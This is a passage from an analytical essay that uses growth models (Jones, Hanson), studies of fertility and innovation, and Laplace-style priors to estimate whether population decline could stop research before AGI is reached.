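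On these numbers the world would have a long time to act, because TFP growth would take about 240 years of population decline to fall from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent. By then the population would have fallen to 30 per cent of its starting level, or about 2.5 billion if it started from today's 8.2 billion.

"Trap" is also a strong word for what happens. People in the model could still have more children after the 240 years are up, but the planner judges that the benefits are no longer worth the time. This judgement leaves out AGI, because every idea in the model improves living standards slightly and smoothly, and none completes a technology that could then do research itself. A planner who knew that AGI was only a few decades of research away would have a strong reason to raise the birth rate even when TFP growth was close to zero.

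The choice between the two outcomes also depends on people's preferences. In one of the paper's appendix examples, extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. The Expanding Cosmos is then no longer a possible outcome, and even a planner who acted at once would choose the Empty Planet. The Expanding Cosmos becomes possible again only if ideas matter considerably more than Jones assumes in his main calibration.

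### Models in which income keeps growing

Sasaki and Hoshida (2017), in *The Effects of Negative Population Growth*, found that output per person can keep growing as the population shrinks, even though technological progress eventually stops. In their model, people move from research to ordinary production, and within a finite time nobody does research. This is worse for the prospects of AGI than Jones's model, in which everyone who remains still produces ideas.

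Income keeps growing in Sasaki and Hoshida's model because a shrinking population leaves more machines for each person. As Jones points out, the model assumes that machines never wear out. At ordinary rates of wear and population decline, capital per person levels off instead. South Korea's fertility rate may be an exception, because it would make the population shrink slightly faster than capital that wears out at 3 per cent a year. Even then, the gain might be limited, because if machines are poor substitutes for people, one person can produce only so much, even with unlimited machines.

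*Rates of Population Decline in Solow and Semi-Endogenous Growth Models* (Daitoh, 2020) likewise finds that the rates of decline needed for unusual results of this kind look too large to fit the data. But it also shows that these rates can be much smaller if the accumulation of knowledge has wider benefits. *Effects of Exhaustible Resources and Declining Population on Economic Growth* (Sasaki and Mino, 2021) adds natural resources that run out, and finds that long-run growth in output per person can be positive whether the population is growing or shrinking.

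However, growth in income per person is the wrong test for AGI, because a small population could be rich in machines, land and minerals while discovering nothing new. The stagnation argument fails inside a growth model only if the stock of ideas keeps growing as the population falls.

In the model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026), research needs money as well as people, and its funding is a fixed share of output. More knowledge raises output, which pays for more research, which produces more knowledge. If this loop is strong enough, knowledge can grow steadily while the population shrinks.

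But the loop has to be extremely strong. If β is 3 and capital earns a third of income, doubling the money spent on research would have to more than quadruple the flow of new knowledge, even with the same number of researchers. Ordinarily, one would expect it to less than double the flow.

Le Van and his co-authors prove that the path is also unstable. Jones's equation can illustrate this if β is allowed to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find. Let β be −1, let λ be 1, and let the population fall by 1 per cent a year. If the idea stock is growing by exactly 1 per cent a year, it will keep growing at that rate forever, because the gain from having more ideas cancels the loss of people. If it is growing slightly faster, growth accelerates without limit. If it is growing slightly slower, growth fades and the idea stock approaches a ceiling, as before. Steady progress with a shrinking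 population would therefore be a remarkable coincidence. Runaway acceleration is a more realistic alternative to stagnation, and the most likely source of such strong feedback is the automation of research.

When the loop is weaker than this, a shrinking population makes knowledge shrink too. Le Van and colleagues write that productivity and output "can still outpace the declining population". This is true but can be misleading, because productivity that falls by half a per cent a year still outpaces a population that falls by 1 per cent.

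### When knowledge is lost

Knowledge shrinks in that model because some of it disappears every year, whereas in Jones's main model it lasts forever. The same thing happens in Jones's model if one subtracts a yearly rate of loss, d, from the growth of the idea stock:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = α × N^λ × A^(−β) − d

As the population shrinks, the contribution of new discoveries to the stock of ideas falls toward zero, while existing ideas continue to be lost. The stock therefore rises to a peak and then declines.

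Even a small annual loss of knowledge makes a large difference in the long run. Suppose, for illustration, that people lose 0.1 per cent of their knowledge each year. Let β be 3 and λ be 1, and let the idea stock initially grow by 1 per cent a year after losses while the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The idea stock then peaks after about 145 years at 37 per cent above today's level, whereas without losses it would keep rising towards 59 per cent above. It returns to today's level after about 575 years and keeps falling. If AGI required an idea stock 50 per cent above today's, the stock would be too small even at its peak.

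A small, constant population is sure to reach any threshold eventually only if it keeps what it has learned. At the same rate of knowledge loss, a population held at today's level would eventually level off at an idea stock about 120 per cent above the present one, because its new discoveries would then only replace what it forgot. A population held at 2 billion would level off at about 40 per cent above the present stock.

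The historical evidence for such losses comes from very small societies, such as the Tasmanians in Kremer's comparison. They had no writing, so a skill could vanish with the last few people who practised it. A future world of several hundred million people would have libraries and computers to record such skills.

Jones acknowledges that some civilisations lost fundamental ideas as they declined. He thinks this may not be a problem in his model, because living standards keep rising and people can presumably still afford to store what they know. This argument is more convincing for a published theorem, which costs almost nothing to store, than for advanced chipmaking, which also takes practical skills that engineers learn from one another on the job. A population too small to support a chip industry might lose those skills within a generation or two, and relearning them later would take research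 effort that could otherwise have gone into new ideas.

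## Why the number of researchers can grow while population falls

In Jones's main model everyone has ideas while working, so the number of people producing ideas shrinks exactly as fast as the population. In the real world only about one person in 800 does research for a living, and that share has been rising. Research effort is better written as a product:

R = N × s × q

Research effort is the product of the population (N), research intensity (s, the share of people who do research) and the average quality of a researcher's work (q), so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If each year the population falls by 1 per cent, research intensity rises by 2 per cent and quality stays the same, research effort still grows by 1 per cent a year.

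The stagnation argument therefore holds only if intensity and quality eventually stop rising. They surely will, but the timing matters a great deal, because until then the number of researchers could grow every year even as the population shrinks.

### Where past growth came from

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) estimates the sources of growth in American income per person since the 1950s, which averaged about 2 per cent a year.

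| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Rising research intensity | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |

Jones attributes around 20 per cent of the total to population growth and more than 80 per cent to everything else. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) gives 15 and 85 per cent, which is closer to the rounded figures in the table.

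The estimate for education is fairly solid, because average schooling rose by a little under a year per decade and each extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 per cent. The estimate for talent is less certain. It comes from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, which notes that white men made up 94 per cent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 per cent in 2010. But Jones says he only "pencils in" the 0.3 points, since other research finds that American manufacturing has got worse at putting resources where they are most useful.

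After subtracting the other items, Jones attributes the remaining 1 percentage point of annual growth to new ideas. To split it between research intensity and population, he assumes that the idea stock grows a third as fast as the number of researchers, as β = 3 and λ = 1 imply in the long run. The labour force grew by about 1 per cent a year, so it accounts for a third of a point. Research intensity accounts for the rest, which implies that it rose by 2 per cent a year. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, partly because official statistics probably miss a lot of research.

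The part of the table that matters for AGI is the 1 percentage point of income growth that came from ideas, because sending more people to work makes a country richer without adding new ideas. Population growth accounts for a third of that point, about twice its share of income growth as a whole. The headline figure of 15 or 20 per cent therefore understates population's importance to discovery.

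Even so, the same assumptions imply that progress could have continued despite a shrinking workforce. If the American labour force had fallen by 1 per cent a year since 1950 and research intensity had still risen by 2 per cent a year, ideas would have added a third of a percentage point to annual growth instead of one point.

### Why Jones calls these sources temporary

A rising share of people doing research, longer schooling and falling discrimination can each leave a country permanently richer, but all three have limits, and each adds to growth only while it continues. In the United States, rising education has nearly stopped adding to growth. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and it has risen much more slowly among recent cohorts.

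Improving the quality of researchers could replace adding more of them forever only if quality could grow without limit. The economist Robert Lucas built a model of human capital in which it can. Jones objects that the model requires a child whose parents had twice as much human capital to learn exactly twice as much per hour at school, and he finds essentially no evidence for this. If each year of schooling instead makes a researcher about 5 per cent more productive, 20 years of schooling make a large difference, but the next generation, if it also gets 20 years, is no more productive than the one before.

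A temporary burst of growth can still last a very long time. Jones calculates how quickly such a burst fades after, for example, a permanent rise in research intensity. If the burst lifts growth in the idea stock from 1 per cent a year to 2 per cent, half the gain is gone after 14 years when β is 3. With the β of 0.2 that he reports for computer chips, it takes about 200 years. If the ideas behind AGI resemble chip design, a larger research workforce should therefore keep growth in those ideas higher for much longer than the figures for the whole economy suggest.

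Growth in research employment seems to be slowing. In America it was 3.2 per cent a year between 1981 and 2002 but 2.1 per cent between 2002 and 2014. In Japan, it fell from 3.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which is worrying because Japan is further into population decline than most rich countries. But in the 15 countries that made up the European Union before 2004, research employment was still growing by 3.1 per cent a year up to 2015, decades after Britain and France had dropped below replacement fertility.

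### How many researchers there are and how many there could be

The world had 1,105 researchers per million people in 2013 and 1,244 in 2019, according to *number of researchers per million inhabitants by region*, a table from ALECSO, the Arab League's education and science agency. That is an increase of 2 per cent a year. The world population in 2019 was about 7.7 billion, so there were between 9 and 10 million researchers, or 0.12 per cent of humanity. Because the population was also growing, the number of researchers rose by about 3 per cent a year.

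The true number of people looking for new ideas is larger than the surveyed figures. Our World in Data explains that the surveys rely on registers of organisations known to do research, and try to add new or occasional ones. The surveys can easily miss a start-up founder, whose work Jones thinks should arguably count as research.

North America and Western Europe had 4,461 researchers per million people in 2019, 3.6 times the world average. East Asia and the Pacific had 1,576, and the Arab countries had 638. Most of the world therefore has far fewer researchers per person than North America and Western Europe, where several hundred million people live.

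China and India account for much of the gap. Each has as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and in 1970 both were too poor to contribute much to the world's stock of ideas. That has changed, especially in China. By one count Jones cites, Tsinghua University in Beijing produced more of the most cited papers in science and engineering from 2013 to 2016 than any other university. If China and India reached the research intensity of North America and Western Europe at their present populations, they would together have nearly 13 million researchers, more than the whole world had in 2019.

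Women are another large source of potential researchers. They made up 4 per cent of the inventors in patent records in 1976 and 12 per cent in 2020. If the number of female inventors rose to match the number of male inventors, there would be 76 per cent more inventors in total.

It is easy to work out how long changes like these could make up for a falling population. If research effort can rise by a factor k before it hits a limit, and the population falls at a yearly rate η, then

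years offset = ln(k) ÷ η

The table applies this to a decline of 1 per cent a year and to the 3.35 per cent that South Korea's fertility rate would eventually produce.

| Change | Increase | Years offset at 1% decline | Years offset at 3.35% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many women inventors as men | 1.76 times | 57 | 17 |
| World reaches the research intensity of North America and Western Europe | 3.6 times | 128 | 38 |
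| One field grows as much as chip research did | 18 times | 289 | 86 |
| One person in ten does research | 80 times | 439 | 131 |

These figures can't be added together, because they overlap: hiring more women is one way to raise research intensity. The last row is hardly realistic. A society with a tenth of its people in research would employ many who had little talent for it, and average quality would fall. The second row only requires the rest of the world to do what rich countries do now, and it would make up for more than a century of population decline at 1 per cent a year.

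However, some of this room will be used up before the decline starts. If research intensity kept rising by 2 per cent a year from 2019, the world would reach the North American and Western European level in about 2084, roughly when the UN expects population to peak. By then there would be about 46 million researchers. If intensity then stayed constant and the population fell by 1 per cent a year, the number of researchers would not drop back to its 2019 level until about 2240. Starting from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's lower and earlier peak, it would reach that level around 2200.

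A steady 2 per cent rise for 65 years is an assumption, and poor countries might fail to build the universities and companies it would require. But the number of researchers will almost certainly grow for the next few decades. The economist David Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, cites a projection in which world population starts to fall in 2075 while the number of people with a secondary education keeps growing until at least 2100. He also notes that raising the birth rate is an inefficient way to get more scientists, when governments could educate more of the people already alive.

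### Moving researchers into AI

The number of AI researchers depends even less on the birth rate than the number of researchers in general does, because a small field can grow by recruiting from larger ones. Physicists, mathematicians and software engineers can retrain in a few years.

The chip research workforce doubled roughly every decade between the early 1970s and the 2010s, growing by about 7 per cent a year, because better chips were worth a lot of money to the companies that hired the researchers. If the world's population had been falling by 1 per cent a year over that period instead of growing by about 1.5 per cent, and the share of people going into chip research had still risen as fast as it did, the workforce would have grown by more than 4 per cent a year.

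Estimates of the size of the AI workforce depend on whether they include the engineers who build and run the systems. A round figure of 100,000 people, used here for illustration, is about 1 per cent of the world's researchers. If the total number of researchers shrank by 1 per cent a year, keeping 100,000 people in AI would require 2.7 per cent of all researchers after a century and 18 per cent after 289 years. Companies and governments that still wanted AGI could presumably manage that.

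The objection to this calculation is that AI research depends on other fields. AI developers need better chips, power stations and scientific instruments, and the fields that produce them would be losing people while AI held steady. Recruits from further afield might also be less suited to the work. Both effects would shorten the 289-year offset, but they would have to be enormous to bring it below the few decades in which most of the present competition to build AGI is taking place.

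### What an older workforce would cost

Low fertility makes a workforce older as well as smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues cite projections that people over 45 will make up about 60 per cent of the labour force in countries such as China, Japan and South Korea by 2050. They also cite studies in which older workers were less productive, and older populations were less inventive and less likely to start companies.

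In a model by Weil and a co-author, the workforce of a country with few births is technologically behind because its members, and the people who taught them, finished their education longer ago. But older workers also have more experience, and some discoveries need decades of it. Outdated training probably hurts a fast-moving field like machine learning more than most.

Suppose, pessimistically, that researchers over 45 are only half as productive as younger ones, and that their share of the research workforce rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Average output per researcher would fall by 12.5 per cent, which is only about as much as a population shrinking by 1 per cent a year would fall in 13 years.

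The shift to an older population would also happen only once. If birth and death rates stay the same for long enough, the mix of ages becomes constant, even while the population shrinks. Weil calculates that if people of all ages had the same needs, consumption per person in a country shrinking by 2 per cent a year forever would be only 7.5 per cent lower than in one with a constant population. Allowing for the higher needs of the old, it would be 14.5 per cent lower. His calculation leaves out any effect on technology, but it shows that an older age structure does not by itself do more and more damage.

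Research intensity is harder to raise while a population is ageing. South Korea's working-age share of the population will be 27.5 per cent lower in 2050 than in 2020. If the same proportion of working-age Koreans did research, the country's research intensity would fall by the same percentage. Pensions and health care would also compete with universities for public money. The rise in research intensity is therefore least secure in the countries that are ageing fastest, some of which are among the world's main producers of technology.

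### Do countries with fewer births innovate less?

Acemoglu and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to determine from historical data whether population decline could halt technological progress, and concluded that it could not. They found that countries with lower birth rates later had faster growth in output per working-age adult.

The main sample covers 107 countries with more than a million people, excluding tax havens such as Ireland and Singapore and countries in severe crisis. The study compares each country's birth rate in 1950 with its economic growth from 1970 to 2020. Booming countries attract young migrants, so a simple comparison of growth with the size of the workforce would confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, the study uses birth rates from 20 years before the growth period begins. People born around 1950 entered the workforce around 1970, but nobody could know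 when they were born how the economy would do after 1970. The comparison also adjusts for each country's income in 1970 and for its numbers of younger and older adults.

Where the birth rate was lower by one birth per 100 people, output per working-age adult was about 26 per cent higher by 2020. Total output was roughly the same, even with fewer workers. The pattern was similar but weaker across 722 local labour markets in the United States. Those with a birth rate lower by the same amount in 1940 had wages about 16 per cent higher by 2020.

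Their explanation is that when young workers are scarce, firms have more reason to invent and buy machines that do the work. This raises output only if the technology replaces labour, because technology that makes workers more useful becomes less attractive when there are fewer of them. Several findings fit this explanation. Thirty years after the smaller generation reached working age, TFP was about 16 per cent higher in countries with the lower birth rate. High-tech goods made up a larger share of those countries' exports, and more of their patents were in information technology and labour-intensive industries, as a share of the total. The result for automation patents was less certain, and was statistically significant only in the first decade.

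Acemoglu and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations, finding that women did not work more and people did not get more schooling in countries with lower birth rates.

A separate test used deaths in the Second World War. Most of the soldiers who died were young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age structure much. Among 31 countries, losing 1 per cent of the population as soldiers was associated with income per person about 9.5 per cent higher in 1985. Losing 1 per cent as civilians was associated with income about 3.5 per cent lower, although that estimate was imprecise. A shortage of young workers therefore seems to raise income, while a general loss of people may lower it. Only the second effect would continue once a shrinking population had stopped getting older.

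Acemoglu and colleagues also write that their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive economic growth. The study can't support this conclusion. Ideas spread across borders, so comparing countries removes most of the effect Jones's model describes. The patent results also measure only shares of each country's patents, so they show that inventors shifted towards labour-saving inventions, not that they invented more.

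### The critics of the study

The economics blogger Noah Smith takes the idea seriously but doubts the evidence. His strongest objection is that the country-level result weakens as the researchers adjust for more differences between countries. When they adjust for education, urbanisation and world region together, the 26 per cent advantage shrinks to about 4 per cent, with a margin of error several times that size. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary of the study, calls the relationship robust to adjustments for these factors, which overstates the strength of the 50-year comparison. The result holds up somewhat better when the researchers split the period in two.

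Smith adds that countries differ in many ways that nobody has measured. If adjusting for a few measured differences removes most of an effect, adjusting for the unmeasured ones might remove the rest. He points out that the study doesn't adjust for institutions, which Acemoglu has long argued are the main cause of prosperity.

He also objects to the researchers' claim that lower birth rates did not harm total output. Their estimate is so imprecise that a birth rate one point lower could have coincided with total output 25 per cent lower or 29 per cent higher.

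The American results are statistically stronger, but Smith explains them differently. Places like Boston and San Francisco had few births in 1940 and fast wage growth after 1970, when talented people were moving there to work in technology and biotech, and companies followed them. This could have produced the same pattern without any shortage of labour. The study adjusts wages for education, age, sex and race, but education is a crude measure of talent.

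Smith also argues that population decline could weaken the incentive to invent, because fewer people means fewer customers. An earlier study that Acemoglu co-wrote found that larger markets led to more pharmaceutical innovation. With fewer workers and fewer customers, companies might have good reason to automate their factories but less reason to develop new products.

Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion from Acemoglu and his co-authors. Maestas, Mullen and Powell found that productivity grew more slowly in American states that were ageing faster, and a study of rich countries by Aksoy and others linked low fertility to slower growth. Fumio Hayashi found that lower birth rates helped countries above replacement fertility and hurt those below it. Acemoglu and his co-authors reply that the results of Maestas and Hayashi change with the choice of sample and control variables.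 They may be right, but Smith makes the same criticism of their results.

Even if the study is right about the past, it covers a period when hardly any country had very low fertility. Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, says that seven decades of data contain "nothing remotely comparable" to today's lowest rates. A regression treats fertility rates of 1.56 and 0.75 as two points on the same line, although about 11 times as much of a population would remain after a century at the first rate as at the second. Fernández-Villaverde told the Works in Progress podcast that low fertility has both good and bad effects, and is harmful mainly when it is extremely low. Acemoglu and colleagues concede in their conclusion that such rapid demographic changes lie outside the historical evidence.

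The study suggests that ageing countries need not fall behind, and that labour shortages direct money towards automation. AI is itself a labour-saving technology, so the early decades of population decline might increase spending on AI even as they reduce the number of future researchers.

### How large the effect on living standards would be

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect slow growth to be the most important economic consequence of low fertility, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Weil is less worried. In *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (2026), he uses simulations and official projections that vary only the fertility rate, and finds that continued low fertility would probably lower American consumption per person, but only slightly and after a long delay.

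Weil's small total accounts for Jones's argument about slower idea production, along with the effects of supporting the old, investment in capital, government debt and natural resources. In his earlier paper, Weil argues that slower idea production should take a long time to have an effect, because the world's stock of researchers will keep growing for decades and, even in Jones's model, a change in population growth affects technology only with "an extremely long lag". The stock of ideas could still reach a ceiling several centuries from now, so a small loss for Americans is compatible with a very large loss of future discoveries.

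Weil also finds that raising fertility back to replacement would lower the standard of living for several decades, because parents and governments would have to support and educate the additional children before they started work. A child born in 2027 would be unlikely to finish a doctorate before the mid-2050s, so higher birth rates could add almost no researchers to an AGI project before then.

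## How much research would remain, and whether it would be enough for AGI

Research could fade away completely and still have produced AGI first. Population decline prevents AGI only if

A* < A_AGI

where A* is the ceiling that the idea stock approaches and A_AGI is the AGI threshold. The left side depends on how fast the population falls, how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long research intensity keeps rising. The right side depends on how hard AGI is to build, which has nothing to do with birth rates. Growth theorists have a good deal to say about the left side and almost nothing about the right.

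Suppose AGI needs an idea stock 50 per cent above today's, and that knowledge lasts forever. If β is 3, λ is 1 and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, the ceiling is 59 per cent above today's level, and the world would reach AGI after about 157 years. If the population fell at the rate South Korea's fertility implies, the ceiling would be only 24 per cent above today's level, and the world would never reach AGI. But the 50 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows what level of productivity AGI requires. It therefore helps to express the threshold and the ceiling in a unit that people have at least tried to estimate, such as years of progress or amounts of research.

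### Hanson's formula

In 2023 Hanson asked on Overcoming Bias how much innovation the world would get before its long pause. He starts from the claim, which he defended in an earlier post there, that yearly innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. People try the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which slows growth, but a richer world that knows more can pursue new ones more easily, which speeds it up. Apart from a few rare jumps, growth has been roughly exponential, so he infers that the two effects nearly cancel. If the economy then shrank to a third of its peak, innovation would fall to a third of its peak rate or less. He grants that there are probably other ways to promote innovation, but thinks firms and governments have tried them for a long time without much success.

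He also assumes that total innovation so far is proportional to all past economic activity added together. This lets him replace an endless decline with an equivalent period of growth. Imagine two economies that both start with an output of 1 a year. One doubles every D years and the other halves every H years. Over T years, the growing economy produces

(D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

Over the whole of the future, the shrinking one produces

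H ÷ ln 2

The two totals are equal when 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, which gives Hanson's formula:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

If D and H are equal, for example, an endless decline yields as much innovation as one more doubling would have.

The world economy has doubled every 23.9 years on average since 1980. Hanson assumes that it keeps growing at this rate for 30 years and then shrinks as fast as the population does. The 30-year figure is consistent with what Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson about when the population will peak.

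| Fertility rate | Halving time (H) | Progress after the peak | Total progress left | Future activity ÷ all past activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years | 58 years | 4.4 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years | 73 years | 7.4 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 62 years | 92 years | 13.4 |

These figures are years of progress at the pace of uninterrupted growth, not calendar years. In the middle row, the world would get closer and closer to the level that uninterrupted growth would have reached by about 2097, without ever quite reaching it. The fertility rate of 1.68 is slightly too low for the 120-year halving time given with it. If replacement is 2.1, as the other two rows imply, that halving time corresponds to a rate of about 1.77. At 1.68, the population would halve every 93 years, leaving 85 years of progress instead of 92.

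Hanson notes that his estimate overstates the total amount of research because it assumes a sudden switch from growth to decline, whereas a real economy would slow down first. A shrinking economy would also lose economies of scale and have fewer young people, who innovate more. He doubts that any of this changes the answer much, and concludes that it will be "quite a challenge to achieve human level AI by this deadline". He adds that deliberately slowing AI down would make the deadline even harder to meet.

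The table's last column follows from Hanson's assumptions, though it is not in his post. It makes the outlook seem much less bleak. In an economy that doubles every 24 years, about half of all economic activity so far has taken place in the past 24 years. Another 73 years of such growth would therefore produce over seven times as much activity as all of history so far. If innovation depends on cumulative activity, most innovation is still to come, even in Hanson's scenario.

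Hanson's formula also doesn't allow for research intensity to rise, but the chip industry expanded its research workforce 18-fold while the world economy grew much less. His remark about failed attempts to promote innovation concerns "local innovation", and a country that can't become more inventive than its neighbours may still add to the world's total innovation.

### Jones's ceiling in years of progress

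Jones doesn't express his ceiling in years of progress, but the conversion is easy. If the idea stock is growing at a rate g, the time it would take to reach the ceiling at that rate is

T = ln(1 + βg ÷ λη) ÷ βg

If TFP grows by 1 per cent a year and the population falls by 1 per cent a year, this comes to 46 years when β is 3 and λ is 1, and to 65 years when β is 2 and λ is 0.75. In the fully endogenous case, where the formula becomes 1 ÷ η, it is 100 years. At South Korea's eventual rate of decline, all three figures are between 21 and 30 years.

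This is very close to Hanson's result for the period after the peak, because the two calculations are similar. When β is 3 and λ is 1, research effort has to grow by 3 per cent a year to keep the idea stock growing by 1 per cent. At that rate, research effort doubles every 23.1 years, almost exactly Hanson's doubling time for the world economy. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year halves every 69 years. With 23.1 for D and 69 for H, Hanson's formula also gives 46 years.

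Hanson's totals are higher than Jones's mainly because he includes 30 years of growth before the decline, while Jones starts counting when the population is already falling. Adding the same 30 years to Jones's figures gives 76 to 95 years in the semi-endogenous cases and 130 in the endogenous one. Their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because both men add up future activity and compare it with the past, and Hanson cites Jones's model in support on Overcoming Bias.

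### How far away AGI seemed

Whether 73 years of progress is enough for AGI depends on how much AGI requires, which Hanson had also tried to estimate. He worked as an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, and returned to a conference in the field in 2012. He guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that the field had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability in the previous 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. Colleagues who had been in the field as long roughly agreed. At that pace, human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

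Over the next five years he put the same question to experts in other areas. Melanie Mitchell estimated progress at 5 per cent for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie at 20 per cent for language processing, and Aaron Dollar at less than 1 per cent for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said machines had already passed human level in constraint solving 20 years earlier. In 2017 Thore Husfeldt gave the lowest estimate, less than half a per cent for human-understandable explanation.

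If a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in 20 years, it needs 400 years to cover all of it at that rate, so 380 remain. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) made this calculation for all the answers Hanson collected and found a median of 372 years from 2020. It then did the same with a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers.

| Respondents | Median years from 2020 to human-level AI |
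|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, about 15 people | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 24 |

These are also years of progress at past rates, so we can use them directly in the threshold condition. By the estimates of Hanson's experts, 58 to 92 years of further progress would fall far short of AGI, but by the estimates of all respondents to the 2016 survey, the world would reach AGI about three years after Hanson's peak, with decades of progress to spare. The answer therefore depends on whose estimates we use, and respondents disagree far more than demographers do.

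AI Impacts suggests two explanations for the gap between veterans and newcomers. Most of the progress may have happened recently, in which case a veteran's 20-year average understates the current pace. Or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating, which favours the first explanation, though only eight of them had 20 years' experience. Language processing has since advanced much faster than Cardie's 20 per cent in 20 years would suggest. According to notes kept by AI Impacts, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning, so he was bound to find a 73-year deadline challenging.

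### Counting research instead of years

Jones's equations can also be used to compare all past research with all future research, though his paper does not make this calculation. When λ is 1, A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research. With β at 3 and TFP growing by 1 per cent a year, A^β grows by 3 per cent a year, so a year of research at today's rate adds 3 per cent to the total. All past research is therefore equal to about 33 years of research at today's rate (1 ÷ 0.03).

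The total for all of history is this small because few people did research until recently. Growth in the number of researchers also suggests a small total. That number has been rising by about 3 per cent a year worldwide, and if it had always grown at that rate, all past research would equal about 33 years of work by today's workforce.

If research effort now began to fall by 1 per cent a year, the research still to come would equal 100 years of work at today's rate, or three times everything done so far. The table includes other rates of decline and the scenario in which research intensity rises until 2084, when the world catches up with North America and Western Europe.

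| Scenario | Future research, in years of today's effort | Future ÷ past research |
|---|---|---|
| Effort falls by 3.35% a year from now on | 30 | 0.9 |
| Effort falls by 1% a year from now on | 100 | 3 |
| Effort falls by 0.5% a year from now on | 200 | 6 |
| Number of researchers grows until 2084, then falls by 1% a year | About 640 (from 2019) | 19 |

The last row is the most realistic of the four for the next few decades, though it leaves out any help from machines. If stagnation began today, three-quarters of all the research that will ever be done would still be in the future, and if it began after a long rise in research intensity, about 95 per cent would be.

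### What complete ignorance would imply

Suppose someone knew only these quantities and that past research hadn't produced AGI. To estimate the chance that future research wouldn't either, they could use Laplace's rule of succession, the traditional tool for such questions. If something has failed to happen in N trials, the rule gives a chance of 1 in N + 2 that it will happen in the next one. It assumes that, before the first trial, every success rate between 0 and 100 per cent was equally likely.

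With research or time there are no natural trials, and Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show what goes wrong. A region has had no earthquakes for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 67 per cent chance of another quiet decade, but treating each year as a trial gives 52 per cent. They fix this by letting the trials become infinitely short. If nothing has happened over a period T, the chance that nothing happens over a further period t is

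1 ÷ (1 + t/T)

The relevant quantity here is the amount of research done, rather than time as with earthquakes. Past research amounts to 33 years of work at today's rate. If another 100 years' worth follows, the chance of never reaching AGI is 33 ÷ 133, or 25 per cent. It is about 5 per cent in the scenario where research intensity rises until 2084, and 53 per cent if effort starts falling at South Korea's rate tomorrow. Sevilla and Erdil don't apply their formula to this question.

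The ordinary version of the rule gives nearly the same answer. According to *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020), if the first n of N trials all turned out the same way, the chance that all N will is (n + 1) ÷ (N + 1). With n at 33 and N at 133, that is 34 ÷ 134, again 25 per cent. As N grows, this chance falls towards zero, however large n is. A stable population would do an unlimited amount of research, so by this reasoning it would be certain to build AGI eventually. The 25 per cent chance of never building it comes entirely from the limit that population decline places on future research.

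The certainty in the stable case is suspicious, though. As the paper notes, scientists who had seen only successes would object if told that an unbroken run of successes was impossible. Laplace's starting assumption gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so it rules out in advance the possibility that AGI can't be built. If AGI is impossible, population decline won't be the reason it never arrives.

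Laplace's rule is also too optimistic about early attempts. According to *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, it would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of trying.

Laplace's rule would have given a 91 per cent chance of reaching the threshold in the first ten years. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to think that the threshold is probably further away than the rule implies, and that the chance of never reaching it is higher than 25 per cent.

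### Davidson's more sceptical starting point

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around this objection in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who has heard only how much work has gone into it and that AGI hasn't arrived. He replaces Laplace's 50 per cent chance of success in the first year with a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 300, which gives an even chance of success within about 300 years. He bases the range on past technologies and on ambitious goals in other sciences, and calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

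Davidson also defines a trial differently. In his preferred version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in all the research done so far, so each doubling of cumulative research contains about 70 trials. He rejects the simpler assumption that every researcher-year has the same chance of success. With a growing workforce, that assumption would concentrate the probability of AGI in a few particular decades. Someone who held it would also remain just as hopeful about the next year after a thousand years of failure. Davidson's version follows from Jones's idea production function if each 1 per cent improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI.

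Counting research in this way gives an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's overall estimate, which also uses calendar years and computing power, is 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Someone who knew nothing about AI's achievements would therefore put the chance of no AGI this century at about 80 per cent.

His numbers allow a rough estimate of what would happen if research faded away, though he doesn't consider that case. Quadrupling cumulative research takes about 139 trials. On his central assumptions, AI research had gone through about 670 failed trials by 2020, and the low starting probability is equivalent to about 1,265 more. The chance that the next 139 also fail is 1,936 ÷ 2,075, or 93 per cent.

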